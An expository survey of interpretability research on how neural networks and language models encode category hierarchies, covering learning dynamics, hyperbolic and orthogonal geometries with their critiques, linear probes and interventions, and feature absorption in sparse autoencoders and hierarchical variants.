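*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2019; first circulated in 2018) explains how a network can learn a tree of categories from plain lists of properties. It analyses a deep linear network, which has a hidden layer but computes only weighted sums, without the nonlinear step of ordinary networks. This simplification allows the whole course of training to be worked out on paper.

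Suppose such a network receives the name of a thing and has to output its properties. Owls and ducks move, oaks and roses have roots, and each of the four has one property of its own. The theory splits this information into independent patterns, each contrasting some things with others. A pattern's strength is its singular value, s. For animals against plants, the owl and the duck each have a weight of ½, and the oak and the rose each have −½. Adding up the weights of the things that have each property gives a vector whose length is s. For the owl against the duck, the weights are 0.71 and −0.71.

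| Contrast | Moves | Has roots | Hoots | Quacks | Bears acorns | Has thorns | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals against plants | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.73 |
| Owl against duck | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The broad contrast is stronger because "moves" and "has roots" contribute to it, while both drop out of the contrast between owl and duck.

During training, the network's own version of each pattern starts at a small strength a and grows at a rate proportional to a(s − a). Growth is slow at first, because each layer's learning depends on how much the other has already learned, then fast, and then slow again as a approaches s. A pattern that starts at strength ε comes within ε of its final strength after a time of roughly

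t ≈ (τ/s) · ln(s/ε)

where τ depends on the learning rate. If ε is 0.01, the network learns to tell animals from plants by about 3.0τ and owls from ducks by about 4.6τ. Psychologists call this progressive differentiation. A network without a hidden layer doesn't show it, because there every pattern covers the same fraction of its remaining distance in the same time.

The time between stages depends on how much the members of a broad category have in common. If they share little, as Rosch's participants found for furniture, the network learns the broad category at almost the same time as the narrower ones below it. The result describes the order in which a network learns categories during training, not the order in which its layers represent them. The theory also assumes that someone supplies the properties, whereas a language model has to infer them from text.

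### Finding room for a tree

A tree is hard to draw on paper because the number of branches multiplies at each level. If every node has two children, the tenth level below the root has 1,024 nodes. If each level is drawn as a circle around the root, the outer levels become crowded because a circle's circumference grows only in proportion to its radius.

Hyperbolic space is curved so that a circle's circumference, 2π·sinh(r), grows exponentially with its radius r. At radius 10, the circumference is about 69,000, compared with 63 on flat paper. Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, used this extra room by giving words positions in hyperbolic space. A tree fits there in two dimensions, with the root at the centre and each node at a distance from it proportional to the node's level. *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings*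 (2018) cites proofs that this works for any tree with arbitrarily little distortion of distances, and that flat space can't match this in any number of dimensions.

These methods are trained on the is-a links, so they show that a space can represent a hierarchy but not that a network would learn one without being given the links. *The Geometry of Meaning* (Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues, 2025) reproduced WordNet's mammal hierarchy perfectly in three dimensions, using coordinates from the theory of relativity, but its algorithm moved the words until every link it had been given was correct.

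Ordinary networks use flat space, where the practical way to represent a tree is to use many dimensions. Suppose each link in the tree is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others. Owl and trout are four links apart, through "bird", "animal" and "fish", so the straight-line distance between them is the square root of 4, or 2. Every distance is the square root of the number of links, but the branches stay separate. A language model with thousands of dimensions has room for many such steps, and the best-known claim about category geometry describes an arrangement of this kind.

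### Higher categories in a vision network

The ImageNet classes include huskies and Persian cats but not mammals. In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) tested whether networks trained on these classes still represent the broader categories. They took those categories from WordNet, found the image regions that mattered most for each one, and trained linear probes to recognise the regions. They then estimated how much each unit contributed to each probe.

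In VGG-19, a convolutional network, the probe for "mammal" scored 0.04 in an early layer and about 0.8 in a late one, where 1 is a perfect score. One unit in a late layer contributed more than any other to the probes for "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and also contributed to "canine". Another unit contributed to both "bird" and "car", and the bird probe incorrectly marked the wheels of cars.

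A probe can recover "mammal" from a network that never trained on the label, but this doesn't by itself show that the network groups mammals together. A late layer separates the ImageNet classes well, so the probe could recognise mammals by adding up the evidence for each kind. It might do nearly as well on an invented category that joins huskies, teapots and fire engines, which is why it is useful to compare results for real and invented categories. The same issue comes up in language models.

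### A parent plus a refinement

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) made a precise prediction about how language models encode is-a links. The prediction concerns the model's last step, which scores each token by taking the dot product of the final residual stream, h, and that token's fixed output vector, g. A token's probability is proportional to exp(h·g), so the token becomes more likely when its output vector lines up with h.

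Park and colleagues require that adding the vector for "animal" to the hidden state h make the model more likely to produce an animal word, without changing the relative probabilities among animal words or among other words. The vector must therefore raise every animal word's score by the same amount and leave all other scores unchanged. This requirement fixes the vector's length as well as its direction. In their scaling, each animal word's dot product with the "animal" vector equals the square of that vector's length.

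The same reasoning applies to "bird" and "fish". Moving h from bird to fish should change the kind of animal but not the probability that the next word is an animal. From such requirements, Park and colleagues derived their main claim: a child's vector is its parent's vector plus a refinement at right angles to it. For example, let

- animal = (1, 0, 0)
- bird = (1, 1, 0)
- fish = (1, −1, 0)

The refinement for "bird" is bird − animal = (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to the animal vector because their dot product is 0. The full bird vector is not, since its dot product with the animal vector is 1. Both "bird" and "fish" score 1 on the animal vector, and "fish" scores 0 on the bird vector.

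Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025), presenting the same work at a conference, listed three further right angles. The difference between the bird and fish vectors is perpendicular to the animal vector, and also to the difference between plant and animal. Successive refinements are perpendicular to each other, as with the step from "animal" to "bird" and the step from "bird" to "owl". Sibling categories form the corners of a simplex, the simplest shape with that many corners, such as a triangle for three categories or a tetrahedron for four.

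Angles depend on the choice of coordinates, and a model's coordinates are partly arbitrary. Stretching one coordinate of every output vector and shrinking the same coordinate of h by the same factor changes the angles but not the predictions. Park and colleagues therefore first whitened the output vectors, which means rescaling them so that, over the whole vocabulary, they spread equally in every direction.

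They tested the prediction on Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, with 957 noun categories from WordNet. For each category, they estimated a vector from the output vectors of the words below it in the tree. The difference between a category's vector and its parent's was close to perpendicular to the parent's vector, and the angles between category vectors reflected how far apart the categories are in WordNet. A later paper, *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), found the same arrangement for languages. The vectors for four related languages form a tetrahedron roughly perpendicular to the direction for their family, and more similar languages lie closer together.

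### Right angles without meaning

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that these results are trivially true in spaces with so many dimensions. They found the same geometry with random concepts and with the output vectors of an untrained model.

Any four points form a simplex (a tetrahedron) unless they lie in one plane, and in 2,048 dimensions they almost never do. So if the points for mammals, birds, reptiles and fish form a tetrahedron, that isn't evidence that the model represents them as subcategories of a single category.

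The right angles need a short calculation. Whitening makes most pairs of words nearly perpendicular, so take four unrelated words, "owl", "teapot", "Tuesday" and "seven", and give each its own coordinate. Now invent a category that contains all four and a subcategory that contains only "owl" and "teapot". If a category's vector is the average of its words, then

- parent = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)
- child = (½, ½, 0, 0)
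- child − parent = (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼)

The product of the last vector with the parent is 1/16 + 1/16 − 1/16 − 1/16 = 0. The nonsense subcategory is a perfect refinement of the nonsense category only because the parent's average includes the child's words. Park and colleagues used a more elaborate estimate than an average, but it also builds the parent's vector using the child's words.

The discussion of an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, covers this effect and includes a suggestion to split the data so that parent and child get their vectors from different words. In the example, the parent's vector would then come only from "Tuesday" and "seven", and the cosine between the refinement and the parent would be −0.71 instead of 0, so they would no longer be at a right angle. But if "animal" is a real component of the model's vectors, animals that aren't birds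 should be enough to estimate it, and the right angle should remain.

Perpendicular vectors in trained models can also arise for a reason other than hierarchy. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) shows that next-token training tends to make the directions for unrelated concepts nearly perpendicular, though it notes that the conditions for this can fail in practice.

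Right angles are therefore weak evidence for a category tree. A better test is to recover the links between categories. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) estimated directions for attributes and predicted that one concept falls under another if it scores highly enough on the other's attributes. On WordNet's animals, the predictions from a Llama model scored 77.1 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both missed and false links. This was clearly higher than the scores for random directions and simple averages. The method could also combine two concepts into a more general one. For "sparrow" and "robin" it returned "avian", and for "dog" and "wolf" it returned "predator", which is a reasonable parent but not the one zoologists would use.

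### Linear maps from child to parent

The work on Gemma covers only the output vectors, which are the same in every sentence, and only categories whose members are single tokens. It therefore can't show where a model stores the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for such links between members and their categories in the intermediate layers of four Llama and Qwen models.

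They gave the models prompts such as "Osaka is part of" and recorded two vectors, one for "Osaka" at an earlier layer and one for "Japan" at a later layer. They then approximated what the model computes in between with a linear map,

parent ≈ W · child + b

where W describes how the later vector responds to small changes in the earlier one, averaged over many examples. Running the map backwards from a parent gives a direction in the child's layer, such as "part of Japan". Sakata and colleagues trained a separate map for each domain and for each level of the tree, and tested it on branches that it had not seen. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

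Accuracy is the share of children whose activations score highest on the correct parent's direction. The researchers also edited activations to change a child's parent. To move Paris from France to Germany, for example, they subtracted the "part of France" direction from the vector for "Paris" at every layer and added the "part of Germany" direction. The intervention succeeds if "Germany" becomes more probable than "France". The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, alongside those of a simpler method that uses the average of a parent's children as the parent's direction.

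| Domain | Accuracy, linear map | Accuracy, average | Interventions, linear map | Interventions, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Persons | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Places | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

Sakata and colleagues measured accuracy only on examples that the model had answered correctly in a multiple-choice test. Some of the maps' errors were still inconsistent between levels. The maps correctly classified dolphins as cetaceans but, one level up, put them under "fish" instead of "mammal". They placed the Chinese city of Leping in India but correctly gave Eastern Asia at the next level. Each step has its own map, so the results don't have to form a consistent chain.

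The links between places are part-of links, while those between organisms are is-a links. The method treats both the same way and works for both, so its success doesn't show that a model distinguishes belonging to a class from being part of a whole.

The other models gave similar accuracies but differed more in the interventions. On examples that all four models answered correctly, accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 0.98 and intervention success from 0.12 to 0.75. In the largest model, Qwen3 14B, the maps found the right parent for 80% of the organisms, but the interventions worked for only 12%. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the mechanism determining that model's answer may not be linear. This gap between the information a probe can recover and the information a network uses is well known, and it was widest in Qwen3 14B.

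The models' vectors have 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions, but both scores were best when the maps were restricted to about 150 to 250. These dimensions differ between domains. When the researchers trained a map on one domain and applied it to another, accuracy often stayed fairly high, but the interventions mostly failed, and for some pairs of domains they almost never worked.

Sakata and colleagues nevertheless argue that the hierarchies have the same shape in every domain. They compared the clouds of parent vectors with a method that measures features such as clusters and loops. Two hierarchical domains differed by 1.88 on average, while a hierarchical domain and a set of nouns from ordinary text differed by 4.87. But part of that larger difference may come from the processing, because the parent vectors had passed backwards through a linear map and the ordinary nouns came straight from the model.

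### The same geometry from word counts

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) show that a hierarchical geometry can arise simply because words that are close together in WordNet also tend to appear close together in text. For example, "tree" appears near "plant" more often than near "organism". Their explanation doesn't involve any special treatment of categories.

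Their measure compares how often two words occur near each other, P_ij, with how often they would do so by chance, P_i·P_j:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i·P_j)

If two words appear together three times as often as chance predicts, M is (3 − 1) / ½(3 + 1) = 1. If they appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, it is 0. In their data, the average of M falls roughly exponentially with the number of links d between two words. For a tree of seven organism words, they use the curve

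f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235 · d)

which gives 1.967 for a word with itself, 0.572 for words one link apart, 0.166 for two links, 0.048 for three and 0.014 for four.

Word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a single fixed vector, is a good test case because it learns little besides co-occurrence. The product of two word vectors approximates the value of M for those words, so the vectors spread mainly along the eigenvectors of the table of M values. An eigenvector is a set of numbers, one per word. Multiplying each row of the table by these numbers, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives the same numbers again, times a constant. That constant, the eigenvalue, measures how far the vectors spread in that direction.

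In the seven-word tree, "organism" has the children "plant" and "animal". Below "plant" are "flower" and "tree", and below "animal" are "bird" and "fish". To separate birds from fish, give "bird" 1, "fish" −1 and every other word 0. The row for "bird" then adds up to

f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80

and the row for "fish" to −1.80. The rows for all the other words add up to 0, because each of them is equally far from "bird" and "fish". The eigenvalue is therefore 1.80.

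To separate plants from animals, give "flower" and "tree" 1, "plant" 1.15, "bird" and "fish" −1, "animal" −1.15 and "organism" 0. The row for "flower" now has six contributions:

| Word | Links from "flower" | Number × f(d) |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0 | 1.967 |
| Tree | 2 | 0.166 |
| Plant | 1 | 0.660 |
| Animal | 3 | −0.056 |
| Bird | 4 | −0.014 |
| Fish | 4 | −0.014 |
| Total | | 2.71 |

The other rows give the same factor, so the eigenvalue is 2.71. The broad split has the larger eigenvalue because "tree" and "plant" lie on the same side as "flower" and add to its total, while the words on the other side are too far away to subtract much. Only one direction has a larger eigenvalue, about 3.47. It gives every word a positive number, so it doesn't separate the branches.

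Nava and Wyart proved that this order holds for any tree in which every node has two children and all branches are equally deep, provided that M is positive and always falls with distance. In such a tree, a broad split never has a smaller leading eigenvalue than a finer one. A word2vec model with few dimensions keeps only the directions with the largest eigenvalues, so it would separate plants from animals but not birds from fish. The theory of Saxe and colleagues also ranks distinctions by their strength in the data, but there the ranking determines when a network learns each distinction, and the data are lists of properties instead of running text.

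To test the prediction, Nava and Wyart sampled trees with three levels of branching from many parts of WordNet, up to 5,000 trees for each top category. They compared the main directions of the actual word vectors with those the theory predicts. The match was much better than with shuffled words, both for word2vec and for the output vectors of Gemma 2B, the model Park and colleagues had used.

This test avoids the problem with nonsense categories because it uses the vectors of individual words, including the word "animal" itself, and never averages over a category's members. Inclusion can't produce the result, so the agreement is better evidence that Gemma's output vectors follow WordNet than the right angles are.

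Nava and Wyart also repeated the right-angle test on Gemma and on artificial vectors made only from the fitted curve. In both, the refinements were nearly perpendicular to their parents, and much less so to randomly chosen parents. They conclude that co-occurrence explains the pattern that Park and colleagues found. Co-occurrence can explain it, but this test is weak evidence, because a subcategory's words also belong to its parent, and that alone affects the angle. Each category's vector came from a random 70% of its words, chosen separately for parent and child, so the two samples still overlap. Suppose a nonsense category has 100 mutually perpendicular words and a subcategory has 10 of them. With averages of such samples, the cosine between the refinement and its parent is about −0.10, compared with about −0.30 for an unrelated parent of the same size, so the refinement is closer to perpendicular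 to its true parent even though the categories are meaningless.

### Statistics or a mechanism

Nava and Wyart write that the organisation of word vectors "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their case is strong for Gemma's output vectors, because word2vec has the same geometry even though it has no layers and never has to answer a question about categories. Finding that geometry in a language model is therefore no evidence that the model handles is-a links in a special way.

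Co-occurrence also doesn't reliably show how two words are related. "Owl" appears with "wing" in text because a wing is part of an owl, and it appears with "bird" because an owl is a bird. M is symmetric, so one can't tell from a pair's value alone which word is more general. Nava and Wyart avoid the first problem by choosing their words from WordNet's is-a tree before they look at the vectors. The vectors for these words are arranged like the tree, but someone with only the vectors would have trouble telling which neighbours are categories and which are parts.

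The explanation is less complete for the layers in between. Nava and Wyart acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover how transformers train, and they left out ambiguous words, which a model can only interpret from context. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared how 23 language models arrange the same words in intermediate layers. The models resembled one another far more than they resembled word2vec or the similar method GloVe, and the gap widened in later layers. Scrambling the context made the models less alike. So something beyond word-pair counts shapes these layers. But Hu and colleagues did not study category trees, and what the models share could still be statistical, since longer stretches of text contain patterns that word pairs miss.

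Word counts can explain how a direction for "baseball player" arises, but they can't show whether the model relies on it. When Sakata and colleagues intervened to move Llama 3.1 8B's representation of the baseball player Hank Aaron towards "soccer player", the model gave that as his occupation, so in this case its answer depended on the direction. The direction could still have come from word co-occurrence, because a model can use any structure it learns in training.

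The interventions don't reveal a general mechanism for categories, though, because directions learned from athletes and scientists had very little effect on organisms. The prompts also asked for the parent directly, so an edit that moves Paris to Germany may change where the model places Paris, or may only make it more likely to produce the word "Germany". Researchers could distinguish these by checking whether the model also gives Berlin as the capital of the country that Paris is in. For an is-a link, such as the one between owls and birds, they could test inheritance. If the model uses that link, it should also answer that the owl has gills after an edit changes the owl's category from bird to fish.

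## Concept hierarchies extracted with sparse autoencoders

The tests of category geometry start from a chosen list of words or categories, usually from WordNet, but a sparse autoencoder doesn't need one. It learns a dictionary of directions from a model's activations, one per latent, and researchers then look at which inputs activate each latent. If there is one latent for birds and another for owls, researchers can try to recover the link between them from how often the two are active together. But standard training discourages the two from being active together, because it penalises the autoencoder for activating both.

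### What the training rewards

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a model's activation vector x into latent activations f, and a decoder, which turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the original vector:

f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

The function σ usually replaces negative numbers with 0. Each latent has one direction in the encoder, which determines when it activates, and another in the decoder, which it adds to the reconstruction. The decoder direction is its dictionary entry. Training reduces

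loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all latent activations multiplied by a constant λ. Many newer autoencoders, known as TopK autoencoders, have no penalty and keep only the k largest activations. Both methods lead the autoencoder to describe an input with few latents.

A larger dictionary has room for narrower latents. A small dictionary might have one latent for mathematics, while a larger one might have separate latents for algebra and geometry. Researchers call this feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple case in an autoencoder for Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. It had one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. Chanin and colleagues regard such splits as mostly harmless, since both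 latents are easy to recognise.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) presents splitting as more of a problem. If a latent for punctuation marks splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, no latent represents punctuation marks in general, although the model may use that category. The general direction is then only a component of each narrower latent's direction. A hierarchy built from these latents would include the three narrower concepts but not the general one.

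### Why "bird" can be silent on owls

In absorption, the parent latent remains but stops activating on some of its members. Suppose a model represents birds by a direction p and adds a direction q for owls, where p and q have length 1 and are at right angles. An ordinary bird then has the vector p, and an owl has p + q. Suppose also that a quarter of all inputs are birds and a fifth of those birds are owls, so that 20% of inputs are other birds and 5% are owls. An autoencoder with two latents could learn either of these dictionaries:

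| Dictionary entries | Active on other birds | Active on owls | Average total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| p ("bird") and q ("owl") | "bird" | "bird" and "owl" | 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 |
| p ("bird") and p + q ("owl") | "bird" | "owl" only | 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.25 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. The encoder direction for the "bird" latent changes from p to p − q, which stops the latent from activating on owls. The direction's dot product with the input for an ordinary bird is still 1, but with the input for an owl it is 1 − 1 = 0. Someone who inspects the "bird" latent will find that it activates on pigeons, ducks and sparrows, and may not notice that it never activates on owls.

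Chanin and colleagues proved that this holds for partial absorption too. If the "owl" entry is q + δp, where δ is between 0 and 1, the average activation here is 0.30 − 0.05δ, so every increase in δ lowers the loss. Their proof applies to entries of any length. If every entry must have length 1, the absorbing "owl" latent has to activate at √2 (about 1.41), and the average is 0.27, which is still below the 0.30 without absorption.

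They also trained small autoencoders on artificial data with four features, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one of the rarer features occurred only together with the common one, the rarer feature's latent absorbed the common feature. TopK autoencoders also showed absorption on similar data, because a latent not needed for one feature can be used for another.

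Absorption was less complete when the data were less regular. When the strength of the parent feature varied, the parent latent still activated alongside the child, but at about 0.22 instead of 1, and it shut off completely when the parent feature was weak. When 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the parent latent activated at 0.67. Absorption is therefore strongest, and most likely to hide the hierarchy, in strict is-a links, where the child always implies the parent.

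### Absorption in language models

To measure absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues needed a general feature with known members, so they chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:". They used a linear probe on the activations for "dog" as the standard of comparison and looked for the latents that best matched the probe for each letter.

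One latent in layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on the word "short". Another latent, which responds to forms of "short", activated instead. Its dictionary entry had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

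An intervention showed that the model used the component of the "short" latent's entry that lies along the probe's direction. Setting this latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other latent did. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the entry.

Chanin and colleagues then defined an absorption rate. Among the words that the probe correctly assigns to a letter, it is the share on which all the main latents for that letter are inactive and one other latent clearly has the largest effect on the answer and points at least slightly in the probe's direction. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B and some they trained themselves on Llama and Qwen models. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with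 fewer active latents. None of the Gemma autoencoders' best latents matched the probe.

The absorption rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where the main latent activates weakly or several latents share the absorption. It also can't be measured in the last third of the model, where information about the first letter has already moved to the position at which the model will answer. Spelling differs from categories such as "bird" in that nearly every word is a specific case that could get its own latent. The experiment therefore shows that absorption happens in real models, but it doesn't measure how often a "bird" latent fails to activate on owls.

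Bussmann and colleagues found an example closer to ordinary categories in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one responded to female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent did not respond to "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents.

### Autoencoders designed for hierarchies

Bussmann and colleagues' remedy is to make the first part of the dictionary work on its own. Their Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, has a series of nested dictionaries. The smallest contains the first 2,048 latents, the next the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all of them:

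loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents.

Suppose "bird" is in the smallest dictionary and "owl" only in a larger one. If "bird" activates on an owl, the smallest dictionary reconstructs p but misses q, for a squared error of 1. If "owl" has absorbed that case, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing, and its squared error is 2. Absorption now increases the reconstruction error, but only when parent and child first appear in different dictionaries. If both are among the first 2,048 latents, every nested dictionary contains both, and absorption again adds no error.

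On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05 for first letters, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary autoencoder of the same size. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the ordinary one needed three. The Matryoshka autoencoder explained slightly less of the variance in the model's activations (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. On the children's stories, it kept a latent for female names that included Lily and Sue, along with separate latents for each.

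In 2025, Zaigrajew and colleagues developed another version that nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionaries. The autoencoder has to reconstruct each input from its 64 most active latents, then from its 128 most active, and so on until it can use the whole dictionary. When more latents are allowed, it gains little by representing an owl with one latent instead of two.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds the links between parent and child latents into the network. Its hierarchical autoencoder has a top level of parent latents, each with its own small autoencoder containing 16 or 64 child latents. For each input, the network selects the 32 most active parents and runs only their small autoencoders. Each of these adds at most one child's direction to its parent's, following Park and colleagues'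 account of a child as its parent plus a refinement. The loss includes a smaller penalty for the error left when the parents alone reconstruct the input, so that parents have to be useful without their children.

A hierarchical sparse autoencoder trained on a billion activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B, recorded on Wikipedia articles in many languages, reconstructed the activations better than an ordinary TopK autoencoder with the same number of top-level latents. It also showed less absorption on the first-letter test and used more similar latents for translations of the same sentence. For English and French, the sets of eight most active latents differed by 8.4 latents on average, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary autoencoder. Sets with no overlap would differ by 16.

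Muchane and colleagues give only examples as evidence that the links in their sparse autoencoder form a category hierarchy. One parent feature responds to marriage in several languages and has children for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. Another responds to the Bay Area and has a child for Stanford. These groups are sensible, but divorce is not a kind of marriage, and Stanford is related to the Bay Area by location rather than category. The design requires only that a child be active with its parent and improve the reconstruction, so a link can represent any kind of association. The examples also show only cases in which the child was strongly active.

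A fourth design changes how the encoder chooses latents. Ordinary encoders calculate all activations at once, but *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) uses matching pursuit, an older technique that chooses latents one at a time. It finds the dictionary entry that best matches the input, subtracts that entry's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left. For an input (1, 0.6) and entries "bird" = (1, 0) and "owl" = (0, 1), the scores are 1 and 0.6, so "bird" is chosen first. Subtracting its contribution leaves (0, 0.6), so "owl" is chosen next. The remainder after each step is perpendicular to the entry just chosen, so the method suits hierarchies in which child concepts are perpendicular to their parents.

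Costa and colleagues compared the designs on artificial data with 11 parent features, three of which had three children each. Ordinary autoencoders absorbed parents into children. The Matryoshka version with nested dictionaries kept the levels apart but distorted the relations among siblings, whose entries pointed partly away from each other. Matching pursuit recovered the relations both between levels and among siblings, as long as siblings were not too similar. Absorption is still possible in principle. If the dictionary contained a unit-length entry in the direction p + q, the procedure would choose it first for an owl because it would match better than the "bird" entry. Costa and colleagues present matching pursuit as a way to study hierarchical features and don't claim that it is better in general.

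### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

Each of these designs came with its own tests, so the results are hard to compare. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven requirements for a hierarchy of general and specific concepts, and a way to score each one without human labels.

| Requirement | What it asks | Score |
|---|---|---|
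| Interpretability | Does the latent represent one concept? | Average similarity of the images that activate it, weighted by activation |
| Hierarchical abstractness | Is the child more specific than the parent? | Share of links where the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Sibling similarity | Do the children of one parent belong together? | Average similarity between the children's typical images |
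| Activation implication | Does an active child come with an active parent? | Share of the child's images on which the parent is active |
| Activation dominance | Is the parent at least as active as the child? | Share of images with both active where this holds |
| Frequent refinement | Does an active parent usually come with a child? | Share of the parent's images with at least one active child |
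| Conditional correlation | Does the parent's activation rise with the child's? | Rank correlation with the most active child, on images with an active child |

The last four concern activations on particular images and detect different failures. Suppose the "owl" latent has activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four photographs of owls, and its parent, "bird", has activations of 5, 4, 3 and 2. The parent is active on all four, so activation implication is 1. It is at least as active as the child on three of the four, so activation dominance is 0.75. But the activation of "bird" falls as that of "owl" rises, so the correlation is −1. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, as opposed to hard absorption, in which the parent is inactive.

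Activation dominance is the most debatable requirement. If an owl's vector is its bird component plus a refinement, the refinement could be larger than the bird component. Grandien and colleagues give the example of a photograph of an egg, where a model may have higher confidence that the photograph shows an egg than that the egg came from a chicken. They therefore expect the requirement to hold on average but not in every image.

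Researchers tested the scores for single concepts and for the tree's structure on ImageNet's category tree, using class labels in place of latent activations. The child scored as more specific than its parent in 94% of links, compared with 50% expected by chance. The abstractness score therefore works for categories that people chose, but it can fail on learned latents because a latent that responds to unrelated images also scores as very abstract.

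### Mostly two levels

Grandien and colleagues trained six types of autoencoder: the four designs above, an ordinary TopK autoencoder, and EWG-SAE, which divides its latents into separate groups with different sparsity penalties. Each autoencoder had about 6,140 latents. They took images from a collection of captioned web photographs and trained on whole-image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2, and on image-patch vectors from the residual stream of Gemma 4 E2B, a recent Google model that handles text and images.

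Only Muchane and colleagues' design has explicit links. For the other designs, Grandien and colleagues treated one latent as the parent of another if it was active in at least 90% of the cases where the child was active, giving more weight to cases where the child was strongly active. The table gives the results for CLIP, averaged over three training runs. Level 1 contains the most general latents.

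| Autoencoder | Latents in the hierarchy | Deepest level | Latents at level 3 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (TopK) | 2,120 | 3.67 | 80 |
| Separate groups (EWG-SAE) | 974 | 2.67 | 3 |
| Nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 3.00 | 2 |
| Nested sparsity | 3,341 | 5.67 | 1,147 |
| Built-in hierarchy | 6,137 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | – | – |

Nested sparsity was the only method to place many latents below the second level. Its longest chain in each run averaged 5.67 levels, and only about 26 latents were at level 5 or 6. Its deepest level averaged 6.33 for DINOv2 and 4.67 for Gemma 4. The other patterns were also similar across the three image models, so Grandien and colleagues attribute them mainly to how the autoencoders are trained.

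The ordinary autoencoder did better than one might expect. Its child features were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings resembled each other. But parents seldom had an active child, and the strengths of parent and child were poorly matched. EWG-SAE brought no clear improvement.

Nested dictionaries improved the activation scores but didn't make the links between latents more meaningful. Most of the latents in the graph were general, and a child was about as likely to be broader than its parent as narrower. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the low absorption that Bussmann and colleagues found, because their spelling test measured whether a general latent still activates on all its cases, not whether latents in the larger dictionaries refine particular latents in the smaller ones. The loss doesn't require them to. Bussmann and colleagues also used text, while the graph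 study used images.

The built-in hierarchy had consistent activations, as its design guarantees, but little meaning. The images that activated a latent were hardly more alike than random images. The abstractness score was near 0, below the 0.5 expected by chance, mainly because the child latents were incoherent and incoherent latents count as broad under this score. In one example, the parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either, and the images that most strongly activated one child had nothing obvious in common.

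This result doesn't refute Muchane and colleagues' examples from text. To keep the total number of latents equal, Grandien and colleagues gave the design only 361 parents. Since 32 are active on each image, the average parent is active on about 9% of images. In Muchane and colleagues' version with about 16,000 parents, the average is 0.2% of tokens. A parent that is active on 9% of images may be too broad for 16 children to refine sensibly. A test with more parents would show how much of the failure comes from the design itself.

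Soft absorption remained in every type of autoencoder that produced a hierarchy. The correlation between parents and their most active children was positive on average but negative in a substantial number of groups, where parents activated more weakly when their children activated more strongly. Chanin and colleagues saw an early sign of the same problem in artificial data, where a parent latent's activation dropped from 1 to 0.22 when its child was present. Grandien and colleagues suggest that autoencoders may need looser sparsity constraints, even if this means more active latents.

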